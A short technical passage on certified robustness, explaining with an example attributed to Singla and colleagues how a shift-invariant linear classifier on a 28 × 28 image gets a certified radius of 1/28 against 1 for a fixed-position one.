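Architecture still affects how large the certified radius can be, because it affects the score margins a network can reach. In Singla and colleagues' example of the white and black dots, both linear classifiers have weights of length 1, so they meet the same constraint. Each classifier's certified radius equals the distance to its boundary, which for a 28 × 28 image is 1 for the fixed-position classifier and 1/28 for the shift-invariant one.
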